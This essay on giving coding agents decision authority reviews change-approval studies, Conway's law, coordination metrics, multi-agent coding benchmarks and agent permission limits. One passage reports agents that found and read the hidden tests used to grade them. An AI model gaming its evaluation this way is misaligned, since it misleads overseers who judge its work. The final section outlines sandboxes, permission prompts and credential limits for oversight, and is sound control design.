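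A bigger problem is that all of this evidence is correlational, and trouble may lead to strict control rather than result from it. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* observes that organizations often add heavier approvals when they have stability problems. One of Lee and Xia's managers imposed a very strict policy on change requests because the project was already behind schedule. In the Norwegian company, the Scrum master began supervising the developer only after finding out that the developer had added the Oracle support. A survey taken afterwards would show strict control and trouble together in all three situations, even if the control had helped.

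Boards may also review the changes that were already most likely to fail. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, collected data on technology changes that firms made in 2019. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that 1.6 percent of all the changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8 percent of major ones. Suppose that outside approval had halved the failure rate of major changes from 7.6 percent to 3.8 percent. Major changes would still have failed more than twice as often as the average change, so comparing the two rates would make approval look harmful.

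The FCA's findings are more favorable to formal control than DORA's. Regulation Tomorrow reports that firms with longer-established governance tended to have higher success rates, but this is also a correlation and doesn't show that the boards caused this. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*, the boards had approved over 90 percent of the major changes they reviewed. The FCA suggested that they might act more as flight control than as a check on quality. But a high approval rate could also mean that teams prepare better or hold back their worst changes because they expect questions.

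A separate survey by the research company Forrester, reported in *The New Change Management*, helps to reconcile the two. It found that effective change management correlates strongly with availability, but sending every change to a board correlates with neither availability nor failure rates. Formal control may well be useful, then, but there is little evidence that applying the same heavy process to every change helps.

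Surveys in which people rate their own teams need particularly careful interpretation. Lindsjørn, Sjøberg and colleagues found that good teamwork predicted good performance in agile teams when team members or leaders rated the performance, but the effect was negligible when the raters were product owners, who represent the customer's interests.

DORA's argument about knowledge supports review by teammates better than its statistics do. DORA points out that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. Teammates have had what Jensen and Meckling call specific knowledge of the code because they wrote some of it. If agents write most of the code, teammates may lose that knowledge and could become nearly as far removed from changes as a change approval board.

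### How a team's condition changes the effect of AI

DORA's more recent surveys cover the effects of adopting AI on teams. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) draws on nearly 5,000 survey responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. It describes AI as amplifying both the strengths of high-performing organizations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones. Harvey (2025) summarizes in *DORA 2025* that AI improved throughput overall but often reduced stability.

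Sev (2026) reports in *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there* that a good internal platform, meaning shared tools and services that developers can use without asking another team, strengthened AI's effect on the organization's performance. Small batches and reliable version control partly protected against instability. Clear rules about AI were associated with less friction. AI adoption improved performance where teams paid close attention to their users and worsened it where they did not.

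This last result is the most specific, and it fits Lee and Xia's evidence that building the right things and building them quickly are different achievements. The result on batches fits DORA's earlier work on approval. In 2019 the danger was that people would save up changes while they waited for a board to approve them. By 2025 AI made it tempting to produce a large block of code at once. A company that makes a fast agent wait for slow approval could have both problems.

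Newer data suggest the same. DX's *AI in engineering* (2026), from a company that sells tools for measuring developers' work, reports that AI wrote more than half of merged code by the second quarter of 2026, and raises concerns about the size of pull requests, developers' confidence in changes, and failure rates. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), DORA's May 2026 report on the return on investment in AI describes a dip in productivity for the first one to three months, and warns that AI worsens disorder in organizations without mature platforms, clear workflows and strong reviews. A company may therefore restrict its agents too soon if it judges them during the dip, or extend their authority before it has seen the failures if it relies on early output.

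None of these surveys tests decision authority directly. A respondent who "uses AI" may accept suggestions line by line or let an agent merge its own work. Good teams may also use AI for different tasks than weak teams do, which could look like amplification.

### Which benefits carry over to an agent

Autonomy helps people in at least four ways: it motivates them, lets them use what they know, saves them waiting time, and gives them a chance to learn. Motivation is the weakest of these reasons for giving an agent authority, which is consistent with the economics of delegation, and it may even be a reason against doing so. Moe and colleagues, citing earlier research, write that people need control over their own work to be motivated and satisfied. If an agent chooses the tasks and settles the design, the developers around it have less autonomy, even when their company has given the team more.

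The advantage of local knowledge applies only partly to agents. Lee and Xia expected autonomous teams to be efficient because they deal directly with users and don't have to wait for a manager. An agent often has the technical knowledge but, as with the refund contract, may not know things that people know, in this case what users want. This favors letting an agent decide how to restructure a function before letting it decide which customers' requests to grant.

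Of the benefits of self-management, speed carries over best to coding agents, but each decision made without waiting saves less than it would for a person. A programmer waiting for approval may lose track of what they were doing, while an agent can start another task and come back. Waiting still delays whoever needs the change and risks conflicts with other changes made in the meantime. That harm is large for a fix to a broken checkout page and close to zero for removing an unused function. The removal is still safer to delegate, so a team can't decide what to delegate based only on where delays do the most harm.

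Learning is the hardest to judge. The Norwegian developers concluded in their second review meeting that they should work on the same tasks and stop sitting alone, but they mostly failed to change, partly because that would have required changing the organization too. An agent doesn't have old habits like these, but it also doesn't automatically learn from one session to the next. Somebody has to retrain the model or save the lesson where later sessions will read it. A saved lesson can reach every agent in the company the same day, far faster than a habit spreads among people. A mistaken lesson would spread just as fast, which is a good reason to require a person's consent for changes to the agents' shared instructions, even where agents may merge ordinary code by themselves.

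## Conway's law and the cost of dividing decisions

A team that divides a system also divides the decisions about how its parts should fit together. The Norwegian developers had split their work so completely that they couldn't use a database one of them had built. Melvin Conway, a computer scientist, argued that such divisions shape the software. By Conway's account, Harvard Business Review rejected his paper because he hadn't proved his thesis. The magazine Datamation printed it in April 1968, and Fred Brooks later called the idea Conway's law in his book *The Mythical Man-Month*.

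### Conway's argument

Conway (1968) claims in *How do committees invent?* that organizations can only produce designs that copy their own communication structures. Colfer and Baldwin (2016) explain his reasoning in *The mirroring hypothesis*. Before design work can start, somebody has to divide the system provisionally into parts so that there is work to assign. The organization then forms a group for each part, and people talk a lot within their group but little or not at all with other groups.

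For two parts to work together, their designers have to agree on an interface, the rules by which one part uses the other. For example, they must agree on whether a price sent between the parts includes tax. Parts rarely fit together by luck, so a working connection suggests that the designers communicated. If the designers never communicate, their parts will either have no connection or have one that nobody knows about, which may break the system. The connections in the finished software therefore follow the lines of communication among the people who built it.

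Organizing a design team already settles part of the design, because the team can't effectively pursue a design that needs communication paths it lacks. A tech lead who assigns the checkout page to one coding agent and refunds to another has also made a design decision, perhaps without noticing.

Dividing a system into parts that hide their inner workings from each other lets people work on all the parts at once and gives each person less to understand. Division causes problems when a decision in one part depends on a decision in another and the people or agents making them don't communicate.

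### Comparing products with the same function

Management researchers call the general form of Conway's claim the mirroring hypothesis. It holds that the ties among people correspond to the technical dependencies in their work, regardless of which causes the other. A company may design its product to suit its departments or reorganize its departments to suit the product.

*Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures* (MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, 2012) tested whether different organizations build the same kind of product differently. It compared open-source software, written mostly by scattered volunteers, with similar products from small teams that worked closely together, usually inside a company. If Conway was right, the open-source products should be more modular, so that a change to one part affects fewer others.

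Their measure, propagation cost, is the average share of a product's source files that a change to one file could affect. In their small example, file A uses B and C, B uses D, C uses E, and E uses F. A change to F could affect F, E, C and A, while a change to A could affect only A. Six files make 36 pairs of a changed file and a file it might affect, and the dependencies allow 15 of them, so the propagation cost is 42 percent.

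| Product type | Open-source product | Close-knit team's product | Propagation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash | MyBooks | 7.7% and 47.1% |
| Word processor | AbiWord | StarWriter | 8.3% and 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric | StarCalc | 23.6% and 54.3% |
| Operating system | Linux | Solaris | 7.2% and 22.6% |
| Operating system | Linux (another version) | XNU | 7.2% and 24.8% |
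| Database | MySQL | Berkeley DB | 11.3% and 43.2% |

The open-source product had the lower propagation cost in every comparison. The largest gap is about sixfold, although the article's abstract mentions a factor of eight. If the type of organization made no difference, the open-source product would have the lower propagation cost in all five product categories about 3 percent of the time. Work on Gnumeric, the least modular of the open-source products, was also unusually concentrated. One person made almost 40 percent of the changes, and four people made about 70 percent. In the Apache web server, which is much more modular, the most active contributor made less than 7 percent.

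These results fit Conway's law, but MacCormack and colleagues acknowledge that other causes could produce them. Open-source leaders may choose modular designs because volunteers won't join a project they have to understand as a whole. Volunteers may also pick the most modular projects and let the others fail, and the failed projects would not appear in the sample, which contains only large, successful open-source projects. Changing whom a coding agent can consult should change the code it writes if limits on communication cause the pattern, but it may not if volunteers simply prefer modular projects.

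### When people coordinate without talking

Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies of mirroring in many industries, with software the most common. Fifty looked at whether ties among people matched technical dependencies within or between firms. Of these, 70 percent found strong mirroring, 22 percent found partial mirroring, and 8 percent found none. Three of the four that found none were about software.

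In open collaborative projects, by contrast, 10 of 18 studies (56 percent) found no mirroring. This is consistent with the matched pairs, because a product can be modular without having a separate group for each module. In several open-source projects, developers worked throughout the code, and people in different parts of the world changed the same module on the same day.

One explanation is that these contributors coordinate through the code. A developer reads the current version, submits a change and sees what happens, and the next developer starts from the result. Biologists call similar coordination among social insects stigmergy. Developers can work this way when they can easily understand each component and change it without affecting much else, and when they can choose what to do without knowing what others are about to do. Where components depend more on each other, a small core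 of contributors still talks often.

Coding agents seem well suited to coordinating by reading the repository, since reading takes them little time. This favors letting them decide alone about small components that little else depends on. But a repository contains only what people have already committed, so an agent can learn from it how invoices work today, but not that a colleague plans to change them next week.

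The review also found ten cases in which organizations performed poorly after dividing their work before they understood how the parts depended on each other. In one of the studies it covers, Chrysler gave a supplier explicit specifications for the Jeep Cherokee's windshield wipers. The supplier misunderstood some of them, the design failed, and the two companies started again. The second time, their engineers met in person and talked on the phone daily, and the design succeeded. A developer who writes a detailed specification for an agent and comes back when the code is finished takes a similar risk.

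Companies can reduce this risk by making sure people know about more than their own tasks. All 20 studies of firms that did something like this reported good performance. But researchers often choose successful firms to study, so companies that tried it and failed may be missing from these studies.

### Organization and failures in Windows Vista

If poor communication damages software, measures of the organization should help predict where the software fails. Nagappan, Murphy and Basili tested this on Windows Vista in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008). Their data covered 3,404 binaries (compiled program files) and more than 50 million lines of code.

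They calculated eight measures for each binary, including how many engineers had edited it, how many of those had since left Microsoft, how often people had edited it, and how many parts of the organization had each made more than a tenth of the edits. Another measure was how far down the hierarchy they could find one manager whose staff had made over three-quarters of the edits. They expected binaries to be more reliable when that manager was lower in the hierarchy.

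They counted engineers because the number of possible lines of communication grows in the same way as the number of pairs of changes. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 32 engineers who edit the same binary have 496 possible lines of communication.

The study used these measures to predict which binaries would be prone to failure in the six months after release, and compared these predictions with ones based on more traditional data. In the table, precision is the share of flagged binaries that were failure-prone, and recall is the share of failure-prone binaries that the model flagged.

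| Data used for the prediction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount and frequency of code changes | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Test coverage | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The organizational model also performed well on binaries that Nagappan and colleagues had kept out of its training data, with an average precision of 87 percent and recall of 84 percent over 50 random splits. It is hard to say how much of this is due to organization, because one of the model's eight measures, the number of edits, also appears in the model based on code changes. The organizational model also had more inputs than some of the other models, such as the one based on earlier bugs, which had only one.

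The study also doesn't show whether a simpler organizational structure would have prevented the failures. Difficult binaries may need more engineers from more departments, and they may fail because they are difficult. A good predictor of failure is still useful for deciding what an agent may merge. A company could give its agents less authority over files that many teams edit, without knowing exactly why those files fail.

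### Who needs to talk to whom

Distance also hinders communication. James Herbsleb and Audris Mockus linked development across several sites with delay. A study by Herbsleb and Rebecca Grinter of teams in Germany and Britain, as summarized by Nagappan and colleagues, found barriers that help explain why. People at different sites seldom met by chance, didn't know whom to ask, found it hard to start a conversation, communicated less effectively, and lacked trust. A coding agent can contact somebody with almost no effort, but it doesn't overhear conversations and may have nothing to indicate that there is anyone to ask.

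In *Identification of coordination requirements* (2006), Cataldo, Herbsleb, Carley and a colleague developed a way to work out from a project's own records who needs to communicate with whom. They call the match between the communication the work requires and the communication that takes place socio-technical congruence.

The calculation starts with two tables of numbers, or matrices. The assignment matrix, A, has a row for each developer and a column for each task, with a 1 where the developer has that task. The dependency matrix, D, has a 1 where two tasks depend on each other. *Individualized Socio-Technical Congruence* gives the formula for the coordination that the work requires, R:

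R = A × D × Aᵀ

Here Aᵀ is the transpose of A, with its rows turned into columns. Congruence is the share of nonzero entries in R that are also nonzero in a matrix of actual communication.

In an invented example, three developers work on an online shop. Ana writes the code that stores each customer's currency, Ben writes checkout and refunds, and Chloe writes invoices. Checkout and invoices both use the stored currency. Invoices also use information from checkout, and refunds take their currency from the invoice. The matrix below shows these dependencies.

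| | Currency | Checkout | Refunds | Invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Checkout | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Refunds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Invoices | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the tasks in the same order, Ana's row in A is (1, 0, 0, 0), Ben's is (0, 1, 1, 0) and Chloe's is (0, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying A by D counts how many of each developer's tasks depend on each task in the project. Ben's row becomes (1, 0, 0, 2), because checkout depends on the currency code and both of his tasks depend on invoices. Multiplying the result by Aᵀ then adds up these counts by who has the task being depended on.

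| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Chloe | 1 | 2 | 0 |

All three pairs need to coordinate. If Ana talks to Ben and Ben talks to Chloe, but Ana and Chloe never talk, the team meets two of its three coordination needs, so its congruence is 67 percent. The measure gives every pair the same weight, even though Ben and Chloe have twice as many dependencies to discuss as either of the other pairs.

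*Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures* (Cataldo and Herbsleb, 2013) tested at two companies whether congruence matters. One had 114 developers working on a data storage system, and the other had 380 working on car software. A file counted as faulty if developers had to change it to fix a defect that had reached users or, in the car project, had survived until integration and system testing.

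The main measure counted two developers as coordinating if they belonged to the same team. With other factors held at their averages, the estimated probability of a faulty file was lower at the highest congruence in the data than at the lowest, by 18.6 percent at the storage company and 7.6 percent at the car company. Working at the same site was significantly associated with fewer faults only in the car project. Higher congruence was also associated with better productivity. These correlations are modest but consistent across two very different companies.

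Files that had changed together predicted the need to coordinate better than direct references in the code did. An agent that only searches for the functions that call its code may therefore miss colleagues it should consult. The earlier study also found that the need to coordinate changed quickly and often crossed team boundaries, so a fixed list of people for an agent to consult would soon be out of date.

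### Replacing a developer with an agent

Now Ben moves to another project, and Ana gives checkout and refunds to a coding agent that talks only to her. The tasks depend on each other as before, so the agent takes over Ben's row in the matrix and his need to coordinate.

| Pair | Dependencies | With Ben | With the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben, or the agent | 1 | Met | Met |
| Chloe and Ben, or the agent | 2 | Met | Unmet |
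| Ana and Chloe | 1 | Unmet | Unmet |

Congruence falls from 67 to 33 percent. If each pair counts in proportion to its dependencies, it falls from 75 to 25 percent. Ben also can no longer pass news between Ana and Chloe, because nobody talks to Chloe now.

Chloe might decide that old invoices should show each customer's current currency, without knowing that the agent's refund code takes the currency from the invoice. A customer who paid $100 and later switched to yen would then get back 100 yen, which is less than a dollar. The invoice code and the refund code could still each pass their own tests.

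It is debatable whether the agent needs to appear in the matrix. Colfer and Baldwin treat a task given to a machine as belonging to the person who tends the machine. By that rule, Ana now has three tasks and only has to coordinate with Chloe. Ana and Chloe don't talk, so congruence is zero, but it would rise to 100 percent if they talked regularly. This way of counting is reasonable if Ana knows what the agent has decided. If she approves its pull requests without reading them, she can talk to Chloe every day and still not mention that refunds depend on invoices.

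Ana could relay information between Chloe and the agent, but she would have to know which facts each of them needed, which is the difficulty Jensen and Meckling described. Alternatively, the company could require Chloe's approval for changes to the refund code. She would then learn that the code uses her invoices, even if she found nothing wrong with the change. An organization that lets an agent merge without approval should therefore ask whether the approver was also learning something that nobody else would tell them.

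Requiring approval from everyone with a related task would bring back the long waits that delegation is supposed to remove. *Supporting Coordination of Interdependent Work* (2009) suggests a way to be more selective. It describes design as a network of decisions that constrain each other, much as the size of a living room limits the other rooms in a house. The idea draws on about seven months of observing engineers building a robot to send to the moon. Some conflicts between decisions were easier to notice than others.

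An agent can more safely decide alone when automated checks would reveal a conflict with somebody else's decision. If it renames a function that Chloe's code uses, the build will probably fail within minutes, and the agent can fix the problem without consulting her. But if a refund goes out in the wrong currency, no check fails, and the company may find out only when a customer complains. A team could make some decisions safer to delegate by adding tests, such as one that buys something, switches currency and asks for a refund.

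### The augmented Conway hypothesis

An agent can sometimes learn what it needs without a conversation. In the example, it could read Chloe's design document, and Chloe could read the instructions Ana gave it. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) proposes extending Conway's law with an "augmented Conway" hypothesis that the structure of software may depend on how people delegate to agents and what information tasks share, as well as on how people communicate.

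They propose representing an organization with four networks:

- which people communicate with each other
- who delegates work to which agents
- which tasks rely on the same information
- which parts of the software depend on each other or change together

Researchers would translate all four into connections among the same tasks or modules. They would then test whether delegation and shared information help explain outcomes such as rework, conflicting changes and defects, after accounting for human communication. If neither helped, Conway's original law would be enough.

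Nobody has yet tested the hypothesis. Wang and Liu say that their framework still needs controlled experiments and field studies. Experiments with several coding agents may isolate parts of the effect, but the hypothesis is about organizations in which people and agents work together.

One of their examples suggests why shared information matters. A shop labels an order "cancelled" both when the customer cancels it and when payment times out, then decides to call the second case "expired." One agent updates the shop's servers using the new definition, while another updates the customer's app using the old one. Each agent's code can be correct under the definition it was given, but the two don't work together. Access to shared documents wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the agents also need to know which version is binding and whether it has changed since they started. Wang and Liu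 suggest that when a shared fact changes, each task in progress should continue, update its information, repeat its checks or stop, depending on how the change affects it.

Testing the full hypothesis will be difficult. People tend to give agents tasks from their own area of the code, so the delegation network may look much like the existing network of human communication. Agents may also change the evidence. If an agent edits 40 loosely related files in one pull request, all 40 will look dependent on each other in the project's history. An experiment would help more than more correlations. A company could randomly give some agents access to other teams' current design documents, keep everything else the same, and compare how often the two groups' changes conflicted with those teams' work.

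## How coding agents coordinate when they decide in parallel

Researchers have tested small teams of agents that change the same code at once. In most of these tests, each agent decides how to do its own part, and nobody approves the choices that affect how the parts fit together. The teams often fail even when every agent has made a reasonable choice.

### How two correct choices can fail together

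Suppose an online shop asks agent A to look up discount codes and agent B to calculate prices, but doesn't specify how to express a discount as a number.

```python
# Agent A
def discount(code):
    return {"SPRING": 20}[code]           # 20 means 20 percent

assert discount("SPRING") == 20           # A's test passes

# Agent B
def price(amount, code, discount):
    return amount * (1 - discount(code))  # expects 0.2 for 20 percent

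assert price(50, "SPRING", lambda code: 0.2) == 40   # B's test passes
```

Agent B writes its test before agent A's function is finished, so B uses a stand-in that returns 0.2. Both agents' tests pass, and the changes merge without a conflict because the functions are in separate files. But when the shop runs them together on a $50 order, A's function returns 20, and the price is 50 × (1 − 20), or −$950. If another part of the shop turns negative prices into zero, the customer gets the goods free and nobody sees an error.

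Either convention would have worked, but the choice affected both agents and each made it alone. A test that ran both functions together would have exposed the problem, but neither agent's task included writing one.

*The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) records a real clash of this kind. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, each wrote half of a small Python program for student records. Neither saw the other's code, and both had little more than the function names to work from. One stored students, courses and scores in lists, while the other used dictionaries, which find each record by a key. The combined program failed all 31 tests, while a program written by a single agent with the full specification passed 30. Chacón Sartori had told one agent to prefer lists and the other to prefer dictionaries, so the case illustrates how such a clash happens but is little evidence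 of how often.

### Two agents against one

Agents might avoid these clashes if they could talk to each other. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each task consists of two features that the researchers had confirmed were compatible. In one condition, two agents each build one feature in separate copies of the code and can message each other at any time. In the other, one agent builds both features. A pair succeeds only if its two changes merge and the result passes the tests for both features.

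Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, both 2025 models, succeeded on about 25 percent of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent working alone. The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps communicating. Their messages reduced merge conflicts but didn't significantly increase success. The agents often agreed on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. One pair divided up the lines correctly but never discussed the values their code would use. In the shop example, A and B would agree on which file each one edits but still disagree about whether to use 20 or 0.2.

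Khatua and colleagues also read through 50 failures to find their causes. In 42 percent, one agent had clearly described its work, but the other carried on as if that work wouldn't exist. In 32 percent, an agent didn't do what it had promised, or made a promise that its partner couldn't check. Only 26 percent came from poor communication, such as an unanswered question. So more messages alone probably wouldn't have prevented most of the failures.

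These results exaggerate the danger of ordinary parallel work. The researchers chose features that overlap, and their own reference solutions conflicted in 77 percent of the tasks. A sensible tech lead would avoid assigning two such features at the same time. The agents also couldn't see each other's unfinished code.

Pairs of agents still did worse than single agents with a newer model, but better organization removed the gap. *Relic* (2026), which presents a system for organizing teams of agents, reports results on 47 CooperBench tasks, all using Claude Opus 4.6. One agent succeeded on 26 tasks, an ordinary pair on 13, and a pair organized by Relic on 28. The two-task difference is too small to show that the organized pair was better than one agent, but the results show that pairs of coding agents don't necessarily do much worse.

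Larger teams may have more trouble coordinating. In a small CooperBench experiment on 46 evidently easier tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30 percent with four. This weakness may be fading too. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests agents on simulated physical tasks instead of coding, found that the performance of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed comparatively stable as teams grew from two to four agents, while weaker models declined more sharply.

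### When more agents are worth having

A company could avoid the coordination problem by giving the work to one agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, studied when a team does better than a single agent. They tested 260 combinations of model, task type and team structure, giving each structure the same tools and instructions and a matched compute limit. The nine models ranged up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

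The preprint *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives results for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues for agents to fix. Overhead in the table is the estimated extra use of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

| Structure | Issues fixed | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 52.2% | None |
| Independent agents whose outputs a program combines | 44.4% | 58% |
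| Agents that all talk to each other | 49.4% | 263% |
| A central agent that directs the others | 50.6% | 285% |
| A central agent, plus some direct talk | 51.1% | 515% |

Each success rate is an average across eight models that attempted only 20 issues each, so gaps of one to three points mean little. But the results show no sign that a team helped, and every team cost more.

Teams did much better on financial analysis, where a central agent raised the average score from 34.9 to 63.1 percent. One agent could read regulatory filings while another looked at the news, and neither had to wait for the other. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the previous one, every team structure reduced performance by at least 39 percent.

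In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, adding agents helps less as a single agent's success rate rises, and stops helping at about 45 percent. In 94 percent of validation cases on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, this threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help. Kim and colleagues call it a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. The figure is rough because it depends on an estimated effect of team size that they couldn't distinguish from zero. Even below the threshold, a team can do worse than a single agent. On Terminal-Bench, a single agent succeeded 34.4 percent of the time, and a team with a central agent succeeded 27.8 percent of the time.

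A fair test also has to give a single agent the same resources as the team. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies of AI teams and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single attempt by one agent. In 53 of them, the team's advantage disappeared once the single agent could make several attempts and combine the answers.

If the threshold holds for newer models, teams of agents will improve quality on fewer coding tasks, because one agent will already do well on most of them. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) cites several other studies in which the benefit of a team shrank as models improved. But companies also run agents in parallel to finish sooner, and success rates don't measure speed.

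### Writing shared decisions down

A company that does divide the work can settle shared choices in a specification. Chacón Sartori measured how much detail this takes. Pairs of Claude Sonnet 4 agents wrote 51 Python classes, which are groups of functions that share data. The agents in each pair couldn't communicate and had opposing instructions about lists and dictionaries, as in the student records case. The table gives the average share of tests passed.

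| What the specification contained | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions and worked examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full descriptions | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Simplified descriptions that don't name the data structures | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Only function names and inputs | 55.8% | 24.6% |

The worked examples made a bigger difference than naming the data structures, which Chacón Sartori emphasizes. They raised the pairs' score by 15 points, and by 24 points in a repeat with Claude Haiku 4.5. An example leaves less room for interpretation than a description. In the shop, the line `discount("SPRING") == 0.2` would have settled what the function should return.

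Even with the full specification, pairs scored 30 points lower than one agent, partly because only the single agent could see the code that sets up the shared data. In a follow-up experiment where the pairs could see it too, they scored 70.8 percent, compared with 88.4 percent for the single agent. Chacón Sartori takes the remaining gap as evidence that coordination is hard in itself, but the paired agents still had opposing instructions, which could explain much of it.

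The model fees for the main experiment were less than $5 per model. In practice, the time someone spends writing the specification costs more, but the experiment didn't measure it because the tasks came with specifications. The writer also has to guess which details will matter.

Some decisions apply to every task, so teams put them in instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that agents load at the start of each session. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) compared 3,602 of these files with the code in 3,346 open-source projects. The instruction files contained 41,090 claims about where files and folders are, and an estimated 2.2 percent of these claims were wrong. The estimate for READMEs, introductions written mainly for people, was 3.5 percent.

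The instruction files were less reliable about which parts of a program may use which others. Ghimire and Damian found 184 such rules that they could check. The code already violated 33 of them (18 percent) when they were written, and nearly all of those 33 were still broken at the end of the study. One project banned a library from its business code when that code was using it in 107 places. The true share of rules violated from the start is probably higher, because the checking program missed violations of 5 rules in a sample of 40 that it had passed.

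Many of these rules seem to describe the design a team wants, not the one it has. This is a particular problem when agents work in parallel, because one may follow the rule while another copies the code around it. The study doesn't show how often this happens. New violations were rare, occurring in 0.29 percent of commits with visible signs of an agent and 0.16 percent of other commits, a difference that could easily be chance. The study also covered only locations and dependencies, so it doesn't show whether instruction files are accurate about conventions such as how to write a discount.

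Agents can also write decisions down while they work. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) recorded 1,902 runs in which teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved small Python tasks. In one task, each agent had a different piece of the specification, and messages per run rose from about 6 in teams of two to about 71 in teams of eight. Requiring teams of eight to share information through files cut the tokens they wrote by about 42 percent. On another task, where agents already passed their work along in files, the same requirement increased the tokens by about 10 percent.

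### Putting one agent in charge

The easiest way to appoint a coordinator is to add a sentence to one agent's instructions. Destefanis and Aste tested this on teams in which two agents had contradictory rules for a valid order. In the main runs, some agents had found and read the hidden tests used to grade their work, so the researchers repeated the comparison with the tests inaccessible. In the repeat, teams of eight succeeded in 69 of 91 runs without a coordinator and 69 of 93 with one.

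This coordinator had almost no authority. Only its own instructions mentioned the role, and the other agents didn't have to send it anything or accept its decisions. The result counts against appointing a coordinator with so little authority, but it doesn't rule out one with the power to decide.

In Chacón Sartori's study, a merging agent received two agents' incompatible code and could rewrite all of it. With the full specification, it scored 88.9 percent, about the same as one agent doing the whole task. With only function names and inputs, it scored 52.7 percent, and adding an automatic report of the conflicts made no difference. A merging agent can know that one agent used a list and the other a dictionary without knowing which is right. But one that reads the full specification and rewrites whatever it needs to is nearly doing the whole task itself, which loses much of the benefit of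 dividing the work.

On all the CooperBench tasks that *Relic* counts as valid, the best earlier team with a lead agent succeeded on 74.4 percent and the best ordinary pair on 59.1 percent. Relic's own pairs, which have no permanent lead, reached 79.1 percent. A lead may help but doesn't seem necessary, though these teams may also have differed in other ways, including the models they used.

### Dividing the code by owner

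Another option is to give each agent a separate part of the code. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats this as a scheduling problem. Agents that run at the same time get parts that don't overlap, and a change to an interface merges before the code that depends on it. *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes that agents declare what they intend to change so that a system can check whether their plans are compatible. It sets out a test on 30 pairs of CooperBench features. Both approaches require somebody to know beforehand which code a task will touch. Merging in order also makes some agents wait.

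The discount failure happened even though the two functions were in separate files. Merging in order would have helped only if B had read A's finished function before writing its own.

How work is divided among agents can matter more than how many agents there are. In another of Destefanis and Aste's tasks, a team calculates invoices in eight steps. Teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine of ten runs, but teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed all ten. The specification told the agent calculating tax to pass the figure on unrounded and the agent formatting the invoice to round once at the end. In the smaller teams, one agent handled both steps and so had both instructions, while in the teams of eight the instructions went to different agents. The teams of eight discussed rounding in every run without settling how to do it.

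Team size alone can't explain this, because teams of sixteen, again with one step per agent, succeeded in all 30 runs of a longer calculation. A tech lead could avoid the rounding failure by assigning both steps to one agent, even if that divides the work less evenly.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Full specification | Time to write it and to make decisions early | Large gains, but pairs still did worse than one agent |
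| Coordinator in name only | Almost nothing | No reliable gain |
| Agent that merges and rewrites | Repeats much of the work | Matched one agent when it had the full specification |
| Separate modules | Planning, waiting and less parallel work | Indirect, from teams that failed at a badly placed boundary |
| Person who settles interfaces | Attention and delay | Not tested in these experiments |

A person could have settled the discount question in a minute, but without a test we don't know how many failures this would prevent. The effort required need not grow as fast as the number of pairs of agents. For example, eight agents working in a chain form 28 pairs but have only seven boundaries between neighboring steps.

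Knowing which questions to settle in advance is harder. Agents could help, since they raised the rounding question in every failed run. An organization could let each agent decide anything that stays inside its own part, but require it to ask a named person before making a choice that changes what another agent's code should expect. This rule might have prevented the rounding failure, but not the discount failure, because neither agent noticed that there was a choice to make. To prevent the discount failure, someone would have needed to write a test before either agent started that ran both functions together.

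## Permission to act while an agent is working

A rule that an agent must ask a person before certain steps can fail if the agent doesn't ask or the person agrees without reading the request. Both failures are most dangerous with commands, because they take effect immediately. Companies therefore also limit what an agent can do while it works.

### Four kinds of limit

A sandbox restricts which files an agent's commands can change and whether they can reach the network. A permission prompt stops the agent until someone approves a particular action, while allow and deny rules approve or block some actions in advance. Credentials, such as keys and passwords, determine what the agent can do on other systems.

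OpenAI (2026) combines all four when its staff use Codex, its coding agent. Codex can write only to certain folders. It can look at pull requests without asking. It can reach OpenAI's own websites but not Pastebin, a site for posting text publicly, and it needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Administrators set some of these limits centrally, and engineers can't override them.

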